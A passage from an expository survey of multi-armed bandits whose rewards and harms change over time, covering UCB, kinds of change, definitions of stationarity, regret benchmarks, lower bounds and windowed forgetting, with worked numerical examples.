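# Multi-armed bandits whose rewards and harms change over time

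## Bandit problems with fixed and changing payoffs

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among a fixed set of options, or arms. The learner does not know each arm's rewards in advance, and after each choice it sees only the outcome of the arm it took. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Researchers use the model for clinical trials, web advertising, pricing, recommendation and the choice of radio frequencies. The simplest version assumes that each arm's rewards come from one fixed distribution. In many real applications, the distributions change over time. For example, bacteria adapt to an antibiotic, readers tire of a headline, a radio channel fills with other people's traffic, and a treatment with few side effects in one group of patients causes more in the next.

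*Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) traces the bandit problem to William Thompson, who wanted to divide patients between two treatments with unknown success rates so that fewer would receive the worse one. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) credits Herbert Robbins with the modern formulation.

### The basic problem and the UCB rule

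In the standard set-up described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the learner has K arms and T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round, the learner picks one arm and collects a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's distribution. An arm's most important property is its mean reward.

A news website that shows a reader one headline learns whether the reader clicked on it, but nothing about the headlines it left out. This is called bandit feedback. An investor who buys one stock gets full feedback, because they can still look up how all the others did that day. A shop that sells an app at a posted price gets partial feedback, because a customer who buys at that price would also have bought at any lower one.

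The central difficulty under bandit feedback is balancing exploitation and exploration. A learner that always plays the arm with the best record so far (exploitation) may never find out that another arm is better, but one that keeps trying every arm (exploration) spends many rounds on arms it already has reason to think are poor. Regret measures how well a learner balances the two. It is the reward that the best arm would have brought in over T rounds, minus the learner's expected reward. If arm A pays 0.6 on average and arm B pays 0.5, a learner that spends 100 of its 1,000 rounds on B has a regret of 10.

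The upper-confidence-bound rule, UCB, is the standard answer when payoffs are fixed. The idea goes back to Lai and Robbins; Auer and colleagues later gave the simple version known as UCB1. After one play of each arm, UCB1 computes an index for every arm in every round t,

index of an arm = average reward of the arm so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has played that arm, and then plays the arm with the highest index. At round 1,000, an arm with 900 plays gets a bonus of about 0.12 and an arm with 100 plays gets about 0.37. So an arm that has averaged 0.5 over 100 plays has an index of 0.87, and the learner prefers it to an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 900 plays, whose index is 0.72. After more plays of the less familiar arm its bonus shrinks and the preference reverses. The logarithm keeps growing, though, and *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) points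 out the consequence: over an infinite run UCB1 goes back to even a bad arm infinitely often.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a slightly different bonus, √(2 log(T²/δ) / n), where δ is a small probability of error that the user sets. With high probability, the gap between the arm's observed average and its true mean is no larger than this bonus, so the index is a confidence bound, meaning that the true mean stays below it with a stated probability. The learner acts on the highest mean consistent with the data. In the comparison in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, a rule that explores all arms evenly has regret that grows like T to the power 2/3, while UCB's regret grows like √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 for even exploration and 1,000 for UCB.

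### Harm as a second signal

Many users of bandits care about harm as well as reward. Slivkins describes the original application as the design of "ethical" medical trials, which gather useful data while keeping harm to patients low. If users subtract harm from reward to get a single score, a drug that cures many people and injures a few can score the same as one that cures fewer and injures nobody. They can instead record harm separately, so that each play produces two observations, a reward and a harm. The harm is either a size (litres spilled, money lost) or a yes-or-no event with some probability (an allergic reaction). The user can then set a harm limit, such as "no more than 5 allergic reactions per 100 patients", and seek as much reward as the limit permits.

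Bandit feedback and the tension between exploring and exploiting apply to harm as well as reward. The learner has to play an arm to learn how harmful it is, so exploring can itself cause harm. Harm can also change while reward stays the same. A new batch of a drug may cure as well as the old one but cause twice as many adverse reactions, and a learner that tracks only cures cannot detect the change.

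### Why a full-history average fails after a change

Suppose arm A pays 0.6 on average for the first 1,000 rounds and 0.3 after that, while arm B pays 0.5 throughout. A learner has played A for the first 1,000 rounds, has a correct estimate of 0.5 for B from some other source, and always plays the arm with the higher estimated average. This example ignores random noise to simplify the arithmetic.

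When the payoff changes, the learner's average for A is 0.6 over 1,000 plays. After m more plays at 0.3 each, the average is (600 + 0.3m) / (1,000 + m), which falls to 0.5 only when m reaches 500. The learner therefore earns 0.3 instead of 0.5 per round for 500 rounds and loses 100 units of reward.

In general, if A's reward is a for n rounds and then drops to b, and B's reward is c, with a > c > b, the delay is n(a − c)/(c − b) rounds and the loss is n(a − c). This loss is the total lead A had built up over B before the change, here 1,000 × 0.1. It does not depend on how far A fell, because a deeper fall increases the loss per round but shortens the delay by the same factor. The delay and the loss both grow in proportion to n, so 10,000 good rounds would have led to 5,000 bad ones and a loss of 1,000 units.

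UCB1 reduces this problem because it never commits to A completely. On the same two arms, again without noise, it has played A about 750 times and B about 250 times by round 1,000. In the next 1,000 rounds it plays A about 325 more times and loses 65 units. It would do better without the old data, since a UCB1 learner that started from nothing at the change would play A only about 130 times and lose 26 units.

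Besides being slow to adjust, the confidence bound is no longer valid after the change, because its guarantee assumes that all n observations of an arm come from the same distribution. Right after the change, 1,000 plays of A give an average of 0.6 with a UCB1 bonus of about 0.12, so the learner treats means from 0.48 to 0.72 as plausible, although the true mean is now 0.3. The additional data only narrowed the range around the old mean.

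A full-history average is also slow to reflect a change in harm. If an arm injures 2% of patients for 1,000 rounds and 12% afterwards, and the harm limit is 5%, the average does not cross the limit until about 430 rounds after the change. The expected number of injuries in those 430 rounds is about 51, which is 30 more than the limit allows.

An improvement in an arm that the learner is not playing is harder to detect, because the learner gets no new data on that arm until it plays it again. UCB1 keeps returning to such arms, but less and less often. After a million rounds with a gap of 0.1 between two arms, it tries the worse one about once in several thousand rounds.

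### Kinds of change

If payoffs can change in any way, past payoffs don't help predict future ones, and no rule can follow the best arm. Every positive result therefore depends on some assumption about how payoffs change, and these assumptions vary considerably.

One assumption is that the arms' mean payoffs jump but stay constant between jumps. The example above has one jump and two segments, where a segment is a stretch of rounds in which no arm's mean changes. The relevant quantity is the number of segments, L, which does not depend on the size of the jumps.

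A drifting payoff needs a different measure. If A's mean slides from 0.6 to 0.3 in 300 steps of 0.001, L is 301, which makes a mild problem look very hard. The usual remedy is a variation budget, V, which limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any arm's mean from one round to the next. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) credits the variation budget to Besbes and colleagues and the cap on the number of changes to Garivier and Moulines. Four possible histories of arm A over 1,000 rounds, with B fixed at 0.5, show that the two measures can rank the same problems very differently.

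| Arm A's mean | Smallest V that fits | L |
|---|---|---|
| Falls once, from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in 300 steps of 0.001 | 0.3 | 301 |
| Switches between 0.6 and 0.3 ten times | 3.0 | 11 |
| Switches between 0.6 and 0.3 in every round | 299.7 | 1,000 |

A budget on total change still permits one large jump. Sometimes a user can rule that out because no mean moves by more than, for example, 0.001 per round. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Suk, 2024) treats this "slowly varying" case as one of a larger family of smooth changes. It rescales time to run from 0 to 1 and describes the curve of change by an exponent β and a coefficient λ. With β = 1, the curve can rise or fall by at most λ times the elapsed fraction of the horizon. With β = 2, the same limit applies to the curve's slope, so the pace of change cannot jump either. For example, if A's lead over B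 shrinks steadily from 0.2 to 0 over a 1,000-round horizon, the change fits β = 1 with λ = 0.2, and the lead moves by 0.0002 per round.

Suk applies the restriction to the gap between each arm and the best arm, not to the payoffs themselves. If the click rate of every headline on a site drops by two percentage points on a public holiday, the payoffs change abruptly but the gaps stay the same, so Suk's measure registers no change. He also notes that a smooth curve can pass through any finite list of payoffs. Calling a problem "smooth" therefore excludes nothing without a limit on λ.

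The means may also move at random, by a process whose rules the learner knows. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example with two arms. Arm 1 always has a mean reward of 0.8. Arm 2 has a mean of either 0 or 1, and in each round, with probability q, a fair coin flip resets that mean. Knowing q helps the learner decide when to try arm 2 again. Suppose q is 0.01 and the learner has just tried arm 2 and got 0. After 69 rounds, the chance that arm 2's mean is 1 has risen to about one in four. Trying it then gives up 0.55 in expected reward for that round. But if the mean is now 1, the learner gains 0.2 per round for about 200 rounds on average, or 40 units. A one-in-four chance of that gain is worth about 10 units, far more than the 0.55 given up. A learner that looked only one round ahead would never return to arm 2, because after a failure its chance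 of having a mean of 1 stays below one half, and arm 1's mean is 0.8. In gradual versions, the mean keeps a fixed fraction of its current value in each round and the rest comes from fresh noise.

The most pessimistic assumption is that an adversary picks the rewards to fool the learner. Suppose there are two arms, and the adversary knows the learner's rule, which involves no randomness. In each round the adversary gives reward 0 to the arm the learner will play and reward 1 to the other. After 1,000 rounds the learner has earned nothing, while one of the arms would have paid at least 500 if played every round. The learner therefore has to randomise its choices against such an adversary. Few applications contain a true adversary, but a guarantee that holds against one also holds for any pattern of change, including those nobody thought to model. Slivkins also lists intermediate cases, in which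 the adversary may change payoffs only a few times, by a little in each round, or up to a total amount. These are the caps described above, with the adversary choosing the worst changes they allow.

Some changes don't require these methods. For example, rewards may be lower at night than by day, and the learner can know the time before choosing. Min and Russo (2023) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* that it is often clearer to treat such predictable differences as context, meaning information available before the choice. The learner then estimates a daytime mean and a night-time mean for each arm, both of which can stay fixed.

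### Restless and rested arms

A restless arm's payoffs change as rounds pass, whether or not the learner plays it, while a rested arm's payoffs change only when the learner plays it. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) expresses an arm's mean payoff as a function of a counter, which is the current round for a restless arm and the number of times the arm has been played for a rested one. Rotting arms, whose mean only falls, and rising arms, whose mean only rises, can each be restless or rested.

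Tekin and Liu (2011) explain in *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits* that the distinction between rested and restless arms makes no difference if each arm has a fixed distribution. It matters once an arm has a state that carries over from one round to the next. They apply this to a radio user looking for a free channel among several. A channel's condition keeps changing while the user is elsewhere, so what the user finds on returning depends on how long they were away. With a rested arm, the length of the absence doesn't matter.

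Suppose the payoff of arm A drops from 0.6 to 0.3 after 1,000 rounds if A is restless, or after 1,000 plays of A if it is rested. A learner that alternates between A and B meets the drop at round 1,000 in the restless case and at about round 2,000 in the rested case. A learner that plays only A meets it at round 1,000 in both cases, so its records are identical. A learner can tell whether an arm's payoff changes with use or with time only if it leaves the arm unplayed for a while.

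Peter Whittle introduced the restless bandit in the 1980s as a planning problem, which Niño-Mora's review describes along with its solution. Each of N projects has a state that changes at random, with known probabilities that may depend on whether the project is active or at rest. In every period the decision maker must activate exactly M projects. Finding the best policy is intractable in general because the number of joint states grows exponentially with N. The problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists regard as stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. Whittle relaxed the requirement to M active projects on average and enforced it through a subsidy for each project that rests, which splits the problem into N separate ones. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) defines the Whittle index of a project's current state as the smallest subsidy that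 makes rest optimal. At that subsidy, activity and rest are equally good. The policy activates the M projects with the highest indices. The index makes sense only if rest, once optimal in a state, remains optimal there as the subsidy increases. This property, called indexability, can be hard to prove, and even when it holds there is often no known closed formula for the index. Whittle's rule is generally not optimal, but he conjectured that its reward per project approaches the optimum as N and M grow in proportion, and later work proved this under certain conditions. If resting projects do not change state, his index reduces to the earlier Gittins index, which is optimal for the discounted problem with one active project at a time.

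Whittle's decision maker knows how every project behaves and has nothing to learn. When the rules are unknown, restlessness makes learning harder. *Learning in A Changing World* (2010) notes that the learner has to play one arm for a run of consecutive turns to estimate how its state moves. The rules may also change. Hung, Hsieh and Wang (2025), in *Non-Stationary Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Provable Guarantee*, study restless arms whose transition probabilities drift within a variation budget, and give the example of patients whose response to a treatment changes over time. A patient who moves between "well" and "ill" with constant probabilities is a restless arm with fixed rules, but if the chance of relapse rises from year to year, the rules are changing. Authors do not always distinguish these cases, and a guarantee for fixed rules does not necessarily cover changing ones.

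### What counts as non-stationary

Most papers call a bandit non-stationary if its reward distribution changes over time. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy object that this does not define anything, because the same bandit can have several reward distributions. In their two-armed example with q = 1, arm 2's mean is redrawn as 0 or 1 in every round. Described this way, the reward distribution changes about every other round. But the rewards from arm 2 are independent fair coin flips, so arm 2 can equally be described as having a constant mean of 0.5. No experiment could distinguish the two descriptions. Liu and colleagues add that any bandit has a trivial description in which each round's distribution puts all its weight on the reward that actually occurred. Under that description, nearly every bandit's reward distribution keeps changing.

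Over 1,000 rounds, the description with a flickering mean uses a variation budget V of about 500, while the description with a constant mean uses none. A guarantee stated in terms of V is therefore either worthless or excellent, depending on which description one chooses. Dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best arm of each round, has the same ambiguity. Under the flickering description, even an optimal learner has a dynamic regret of 0.1 per round.

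Their replacement definition refers only to rewards. A bandit is stationary if, for any list of arms played in order at distinct rounds, the joint distribution of the rewards does not depend on which rounds are used. Otherwise it is non-stationary. By this definition, the example is stationary for q = 1 and also for q = 0, where arm 2 always keeps its first mean. It is non-stationary for q = 0.01, because two plays of arm 2 give the same reward with probability 0.995 in consecutive rounds but about 0.68 when they are 100 rounds apart.

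Liu and colleagues considered and rejected a simpler test, which a problem passes if shuffling the rounds of its complete reward table, covering all arms, would not change the table's distribution. A two-armed problem fails if the rewards come from separate fair coins in odd rounds and a single shared coin in even rounds. But a learner with bandit feedback sees only one arm per round, so it could never discover the sharing. Liu and colleagues wanted any two problems that produce the same experience for every possible learner to fall into the same class, and they proved that their definition has this property.

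In a third usage, from probability theory, a process is stationary if shifting it in time leaves its distribution unchanged. Min and Russo warn that this conflicts with how bandit researchers use the word. The redraw process with q = 0.01 is stationary in this sense, because before any data is seen, round 500 has the same distribution as round 5, but bandit researchers would call the problem non-stationary.

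When the means follow a definite schedule, as in the fall from 0.6 to 0.3, the old and new definitions agree, and the common phrase causes no problems. The objection matters when the means fluctuate randomly and fast relative to how often a learner can sample them. In that case, it seems better to treat the fluctuation as noise around a steadier mean, and to count as change only what a learner could in principle detect and use.

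### Questions to ask of a real problem

Consider a hospital that chooses between two antibiotics for a common infection, with recovery as the reward and serious reactions as the harm. Before picking a learning rule, it should ask whether changes in the payoffs depend on play. Resistance to a drug grows with use, which suggests a rested arm, but use at other hospitals in the region also adds to it. *Learning in A Changing World* considers several players who share the same arms without exchanging information. In that setting, an arm that changes only when someone plays it looks restless to each player. A drug may also regain some of its effect while doctors avoid it. A purely rested model cannot represent this, but Whittle's model can, because it lets an arm follow one law when played and another when not.

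The hospital also needs a rough idea of how fast a drug's effectiveness changes per patient treated, rather than per month. If a drug loses ten percentage points of effectiveness in a year, its effectiveness is nearly constant for a clinic that treats 50,000 cases in that time but changes too fast to estimate for a clinic that treats 40.

A cap on drift per round is credible if resistance in the local population builds up slowly. But if a resistant strain can arrive with one traveller, resistance may change abruptly. The cap would then be false, any guarantee that depends on it would not hold, and the hospital would need a model that allows jumps.

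Harms can be harder to observe than rewards. Recovery shows within days and goes into the patient's file, but a reaction may appear weeks later, after the patient has gone home, and reach the hospital only if someone reports it. In the data, an unreported reaction looks the same as no reaction. If a third of reactions go unreported, an arm with a recorded reaction rate of 4% has a true rate of 6%, which is above a 5% limit even if no payoff has changed.

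## Choosing a benchmark and reading a regret guarantee

When payoffs change, different arms can be best at different times, so the same sequence of choices can have low regret against one benchmark and high regret against another.

### Static and dynamic regret

Write μₜ(a) for the mean reward of arm a in round t, and aₜ for the arm that the learner plays in that round. Static regret compares the learner with the best single arm over the whole horizon:

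static regret = maxₐ [ Σₜ μₜ(a) ] − E[ Σₜ μₜ(aₜ) ].

Dynamic regret compares it with the best arm of each round:

dynamic regret = Σₜ [ maxₐ μₜ(a) ] − E[ Σₜ μₜ(aₜ) ].

The sums run over all T rounds, and E averages over the random rewards and any random choices by the learner. The formulas differ only in whether the maximum comes outside or inside the sum. Here is an example with two arms and six rounds.

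| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Arm B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Best arm of the round | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

A learner that plays A throughout earns 3.0. No single arm earns more, so its static regret is zero, but its dynamic regret is 1.8. A learner that switches to B in round 5, one round late, earns 4.2. Its dynamic regret is 0.6, and its static regret is −1.2 because it earns more than any single arm.

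If each half of the table lasted 3,000 rounds instead of three, the first learner would still have a static regret of zero, but its dynamic regret would be 1,800. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, point out that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion to T, so low static regret does not guarantee low dynamic regret. Over a short stretch, however, the two benchmarks are close. If the means change by a total of v during a stretch, the best single arm for the stretch is at most 2v below each round's best arm. Methods that restart at intervals depend on this bound.

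### Policy regret

Both formulas assume that an arm's mean in round t does not depend on what the learner played before. That is true of restless arms but not of rested ones. Suppose there are six rounds and two arms. Arm A gives a reward of 0.9 on each of its first three plays and 0.1 on every later play, while arm B always gives 0.5. A learner that plays only B gets a total reward of 3.0. In every round the unused arm A would have given 0.9, so a round-by-round comparison sets the benchmark at 5.4 and the regret at 2.4. But the highest total that any sequence of plays can reach is 4.2, from three plays of A and three of B, so the learner fell short of the best achievable total by 1.2.

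Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret for such cases. It compares whole sequences of play, each with the payoffs that it would itself have produced:

policy regret = max over (b₁, …, b_T) in C of Σₜ μₜ(b₁, …, bₜ) − E[ Σₜ μₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ].

Here μₜ(b₁, …, bₜ) is the mean reward in round t for a learner that has played b₁ to bₜ, and C is the set of sequences allowed as competitors. The regret depends on C. Arora and colleagues start with sequences that repeat one arm. In the example, six plays of A and six plays of B both earn 3.0, so the learner has no regret against those competitors. *Rotting Bandits* (2017) uses the best of all sequences, which gives the figure of 1.2.

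Arora and colleagues also show that a learner can have zero static regret and still do much worse than if it had always played one arm. In a version of their example that uses rewards, the learner's first move determines all later rewards. If it starts with A, both arms give 0 from round 2 onwards, and if it starts with B, both give 1. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that chooses its first move by a coin flip collects about 500 less on average than one that always plays B. Its static regret on the rewards it actually faced is zero, because the two arms always gave the same reward. An adversary can assign the zero rewards to whichever first move the learner is likely to make, so no learner can guarantee a policy regret that grows more slowly than T. A guarantee is possible if rewards depend only on the last m plays. By holding each arm for a long batch, so that the effect of earlier plays wears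 off, Arora and colleagues obtain a policy regret of order T^(2/3).

A mixture of rested and restless arms can also be too hard for any learner, even if every arm only gets worse. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves this with one arm of each kind and at most one drop in each arm's reward. For example, suppose the restless arm gives a reward of 0.5 in the first half of the horizon T and nothing in the second half. The rested arm gives a reward of 0.6, which may last forever or drop to zero after T/2 plays.

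If the other arm never runs out, the learner loses 0.1 each time it plays the restless arm. If the other arm does run out, the learner should save it for the second half and loses 0.5 each time it plays it earlier. The learner can't tell during the first half which case holds. The best compromise is to play the restless arm for five-sixths of the first half, which loses about 0.04T in either case. For arms that improve with play, *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) reports that linear policy regret is likewise unavoidable in the worst case, and it instead measures success by the ratio between the best total and the learner's total.

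All three kinds of regret measure reward only, and limits on harm need measures of their own.

### Rates for fixed payoffs and for a few jumps

Regret has two standard rates when payoffs are fixed. The first applies when the gap Δ between the best arm and the next one stays the same as the horizon T grows. A learner needs about 1/Δ² plays to tell two such arms apart, and about log T times as many to keep its chance of a mistake near 1/T. Each play of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret is about (log T)/Δ. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that if a learner does well on all fixed problems, its regret can't grow more slowly than log T.

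The second rate is for the worst possible gap. The (log T)/Δ regret increases as Δ shrinks, but with a gap of Δ the learner cannot lose more than ΔT. Regret is largest when the gap is around √(K/T), which is too small to detect reliably within T rounds but still adds up to a regret of √(KT). With two arms and 10,000 rounds, that is a gap of 0.014 and a regret of 141. The square-root rate grows faster with T than the logarithmic rate because it is for the hardest arms at each horizon, instead of the same arms as the horizon grows.

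The square-root rate extends easily to payoffs that jump. Suppose there are L segments of equal length and the learner knows when each begins. It can start afresh each time, with regret of about √(KT/L) per segment, or √(KLT) in total. Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*, list several algorithms that come within logarithmic factors of √(KLT) without knowing when the jumps occur. The lower bound for any policy is also of order √(KLT). With L = 5, K = 2 and T = 10,000, √(KLT) is about 316.

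### The lower bound for a variation budget

Besbes and colleagues asked how low dynamic regret can be if the learner knows only that the means stay within a variation budget V. To answer this, they constructed a problem that is as hard as the budget allows.

The horizon is divided into blocks of D rounds, and rewards are 0 or 1. In each block, one arm has a mean reward of 1/2 + ε, and all the others have a mean of 1/2. The better arm is drawn at random, independently for each block, so nothing the learner found out in earlier blocks helps it in the current one.

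Within a block, the learner can play each arm about D/K times, and it needs about 1/ε² plays per arm to detect an advantage of ε. If ε is about √(K/D), the learner cannot reliably find the good arm before the block ends, so it loses a constant fraction of ε per round, or order εT in total.

Each boundary between blocks uses up at most ε of the variation budget, since the budget counts only the largest change in any arm's mean. There are T/D blocks, so the whole construction costs about εT/D. Setting this equal to V gives the block length:

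√(K/D) × T/D = V, so D = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3).

The hidden advantage is then ε = √(K/D) = (KV/T)^(1/3), and the regret is of order

εT = (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With shorter blocks, the budget would allow only a smaller ε, so the learner would lose less per round, while longer blocks would give the learner time to find the good arm and benefit from it. Besbes and colleagues prove the bound for V between 1/K and T/K, and show that a policy that restarts regularly matches it up to a factor that depends only on log K.

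For K = 2, T = 10,000 and V = 1, the blocks last 585 rounds, so there are about 17. The good arm's advantage is 0.058, and the regret is about 585. The formula for jumps, √(KLT), gives about the same regret with L = 17. A budget of 1 is a weaker restriction than a cap of five segments because it allows 17 small changes that are each hard to detect.

If the budget grows with the horizon as V = T^β, the bound becomes T^((2+β)/3), ignoring K, and at β = 1 it is proportional to T. Suppose the means can move by 0.001 per round on average, so that V = 0.001T. With two arms, the hardest block length is then 126 rounds at every horizon. The learner has to find a new best arm every 126 rounds, and its experience from earlier blocks does not help. Ignoring constants, it loses 0.126 per round at every horizon compared with playing the best arm of each round. The total loss is 1,260 over 10,000 rounds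 and 126,000 over a million.

This is a worst-case statement. If all arms rise and fall together, V can grow in proportion to T while the same arm stays best throughout, and a learner can still have low regret. But a user who knows only that V grows in proportion to T has no guarantee of sublinear regret.

The hidden arm in this argument is hard to find because rewards are noisy. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, works out how much of the loss is due to noise. Let Q be a cap on the sum, over all rounds, of the largest variance of any arm's reward. Up to one logarithmic factor, the best achievable regret is of order

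K + √(KQ) + (KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KT) × min(V, √V),

or T if that is smaller. The last term does not contain Q. It is the cost of checking arms that may have improved while the learner was playing something else, and even perfectly accurate rewards from one arm reveal nothing about the others. With K = 2, T = 10,000 and V = 1, the formula gives about 583 when noise is as large as possible, 230 when rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, and 143 when there is no noise.

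### The price of logarithmic regret

A learner with logarithmic regret on fixed arms has to play the worse arms very rarely. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) used this to derive a lower bound on the learner's regret after a change.

*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) illustrates the idea with UCB and two noiseless arms with rewards of 0.5 and 0. Over 10,000 rounds, UCB1 plays the worse arm 63 times and has a regret of about 31. Its longest stretch without playing that arm lasts about 800 rounds, from about round 8,780 to round 9,590. Suppose that the worse arm's reward is 1 during exactly that stretch and 0 otherwise. UCB1 observes the same rewards as before, makes the same choices, and loses a further 0.5 per round of the stretch, or about 400 in total.

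The general argument has to allow for noise and for any policy. Suppose that a policy plays some rejected arm N times on average in T rounds when nothing changes. Cut the horizon into M equal blocks. At least one block contains no more than N/M of those plays on average. In that block only, raise the rejected arm's mean until it is better than the best arm by δ. To notice, the learner needs a certain number of plays of the arm within the block, and this number depends on how different the new rewards look from the old ones. If M is a suitable multiple of N, the block contains too few plays. The learner then probably carries on as before and loses δ per round for T/M rounds, which is of order T/N. On the unchanged arms, each of the N plays cost at least the gap between the arms, so N is at most proportional to the regret there. Therefore

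(regret without a change) × (regret with a change) ≥ C × T,

where C depends on the reward distributions but not on T.

So a policy with regret of order log T on fixed arms must have regret of order at least T/log T on some problem with two changes, one up and one back down. At T = 10,000, ignoring constants, these are 9 and 1,086. The lower bound on the product of the two regrets also implies that no policy can keep both below order √T, here 100. Jones and colleagues present a version for two arms with Gaussian noise of variance 1. If a policy has regret R when nothing changes, it has regret of at least T/(22R) on some problem with at most two changes, provided T is large enough. In their construction, the gap between the arms never falls below its original size, and the learner misses these sizeable changes because it isn't playing the arm that changed.

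Zhang calculates the exact trade-off, up to constants, for a simpler family of problems. Rewards are noiseless, the learner knows the gap g, and a worse arm may overtake the best one at an unknown time. If there are two arms and the learner is willing to lose r on checks when nothing changes, it can afford r/g checks. They are gT/r rounds apart, and a late discovery costs g per round, so the loss after a change is about g²T/r. The full formula is

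g√T + g²T/(r + g),

up to a maximum of gT. With g = 0.5 and T = 10,000, a learner that accepts r = 10 has a regret of about 288 after a change, and one that accepts r = 50 has about 100. Raising r to 500 only reduces the figure to about 55, because g√T = 50 remains however much the learner is willing to spend on checks.

Some familiar policies have worse regret than T/log T because they rely on their old averages even after observing the new rewards. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that a single change can cause regret proportional to T for both UCB and ε-greedy, which plays a random arm with probability ε and otherwise the arm with the best average. The worst-case regret of ε-greedy is at least T/8 for every ε. In one of their UCB examples, both arms give a reward of 0 for 190 rounds, and then one gives 0.38 and the other 1. After the change, the learner tries the 0.38 arm first. That arm's average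 rises while the other's is still 0, so the learner stays with the worse arm for the rest of the run.

### From rates to numbers

The rates for two arms compare as follows, with all constants and logarithmic factors left out.

| Problem | Rate | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payoffs, worst gap | √(KT) | 141 | 1,414 |
| Five segments | √(KLT) | 316 | 3,162 |
| Variation budget of 1 | (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 585 | 12,599 |

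When the horizon grows a hundredfold, the first two figures grow tenfold and the third about 22-fold. The table is useful for such comparisons, but it cannot be used to predict how much reward a particular learner will lose, because the omitted constants can be large.

For fixed payoffs, Mendelson and Tadmor quote the classical lower bound as √(KT)/20, which is 7 at T = 10,000. A standard upper bound for EXP3, a randomised learner designed for adversarial rewards, is 2√(e − 1) × √(KT log K), or 309. The figure of 141 therefore represents a range from 7 to 309. For five segments, the guarantee that Garivier and Moulines quote for EXP3.S, a variant of EXP3, is roughly 2,700, compared with 316 in the table.

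The range for a variation budget of 1 is even wider. The restart policy of Besbes and colleagues has a published constant of 6√(e − 1) + 4, or about 11.9, which gives a guarantee of about 6,140. A learner that ignores all data and picks one of the two arms by a coin flip can lose at most 5,000. However, an earlier step in the proof for the restart policy gives a tighter guarantee of about 2,460.

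The constant of 1/8 stated for the lower bound in the 2014 proof does not follow from the proof's last step, because 1/2 − √(log 4/3) is slightly negative. Making the blocks a quarter as long repairs the argument and gives a constant of about 0.09 for two arms. So the worst-case regret that no policy can avoid is between about 50 and 2,460. The rate without a constant gives 585.

Such gaps can persist to very long horizons. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) examines MASTER, an algorithm that doesn't need to know in advance how much payoffs change and whose regret bound has the best possible order. Until the horizon is unreasonably long, that bound is higher than the trivial one, which assumes the learner loses the maximum in every round.

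Over realistic horizons, regret can also grow faster than the theoretical exponent suggests. Besbes and colleagues simulated their policy with V = 3√T, for which the theory gives regret of order T^0.83, but the measured regret grew like T^0.92. Extrapolating from the theoretical exponent within the simulated range would therefore have underestimated the regret, although growth at the measured rate cannot continue indefinitely because the regret would eventually exceed the policy's upper bound.

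For a clinic that treats each of 2,000 patients with one of two drugs and expects V to be about 1, the rate gives a regret of 200 recoveries. The tighter version of the restart guarantee gives about 860, and flipping a coin for each patient cannot lose more than 1,000. The theorem therefore gives little reason here to prefer the policy to a coin flip. The clinic would learn more from simulating both under changes it considers plausible.

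## Forgetting old observations at a chosen rate

A user who knows roughly how fast payoffs change can make the learner discard old observations at a matching rate. The learner can average only the most recent rounds, give older observations less weight, or erase its records at regular intervals. In each case the user has to decide how much history to keep.

### How long a memory to keep

Suppose the learner plays one arm in every round and estimates its mean from the last w rewards. If the mean falls by d per round, the observations in the window are about w/2 rounds old on average, so the estimate is too high by about dw/2. This error is the lag, and it affects an estimate of harm in the same way. The rewards also vary at random with standard deviation s, which leaves an error of about s/√w in the average. A longer window increases the lag and reduces the noise. Their sum,

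dw/2 + s/√w,

is smallest when one more round adds as much lag as it removes noise. That gives d/2 = s/(2w^(3/2)), or

w = (s/d)^(2/3).

For rewards between 0 and 1, s is at most 0.5. With s = 0.5 and d = 0.001, the best window is about 63 rounds, which gives a lag of about 0.03 and noise of about 0.06.

The window only needs to be roughly the right length. Using half or twice this length increases the total error by less than 15%, but a window ten times too long makes the error about 3.5 times as large. Because w depends on d only through the power 2/3, an estimate of d that is nearly three times too high or too low still gives a window within a factor of two of the best one.

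If K arms share the rounds equally, each has w/K observations in the window. The noise becomes s√(K/w), and the best window is longer by a factor of K^(1/3), which makes it 79 rounds for two arms.

A window also limits the damage from a jump. In the earlier example, arm A falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while the learner's estimate for B is 0.5. With a window of 100, each round after the fall replaces a 0.6 with a 0.3 and lowers A's average by 0.003. The average drops below 0.5 after 34 rounds, compared with 500 for a full history, so the learner loses about 7 units of reward instead of 100. The delay is about a third of the window, no matter how long A had stayed at 0.6 before the fall.

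### Sliding-window UCB

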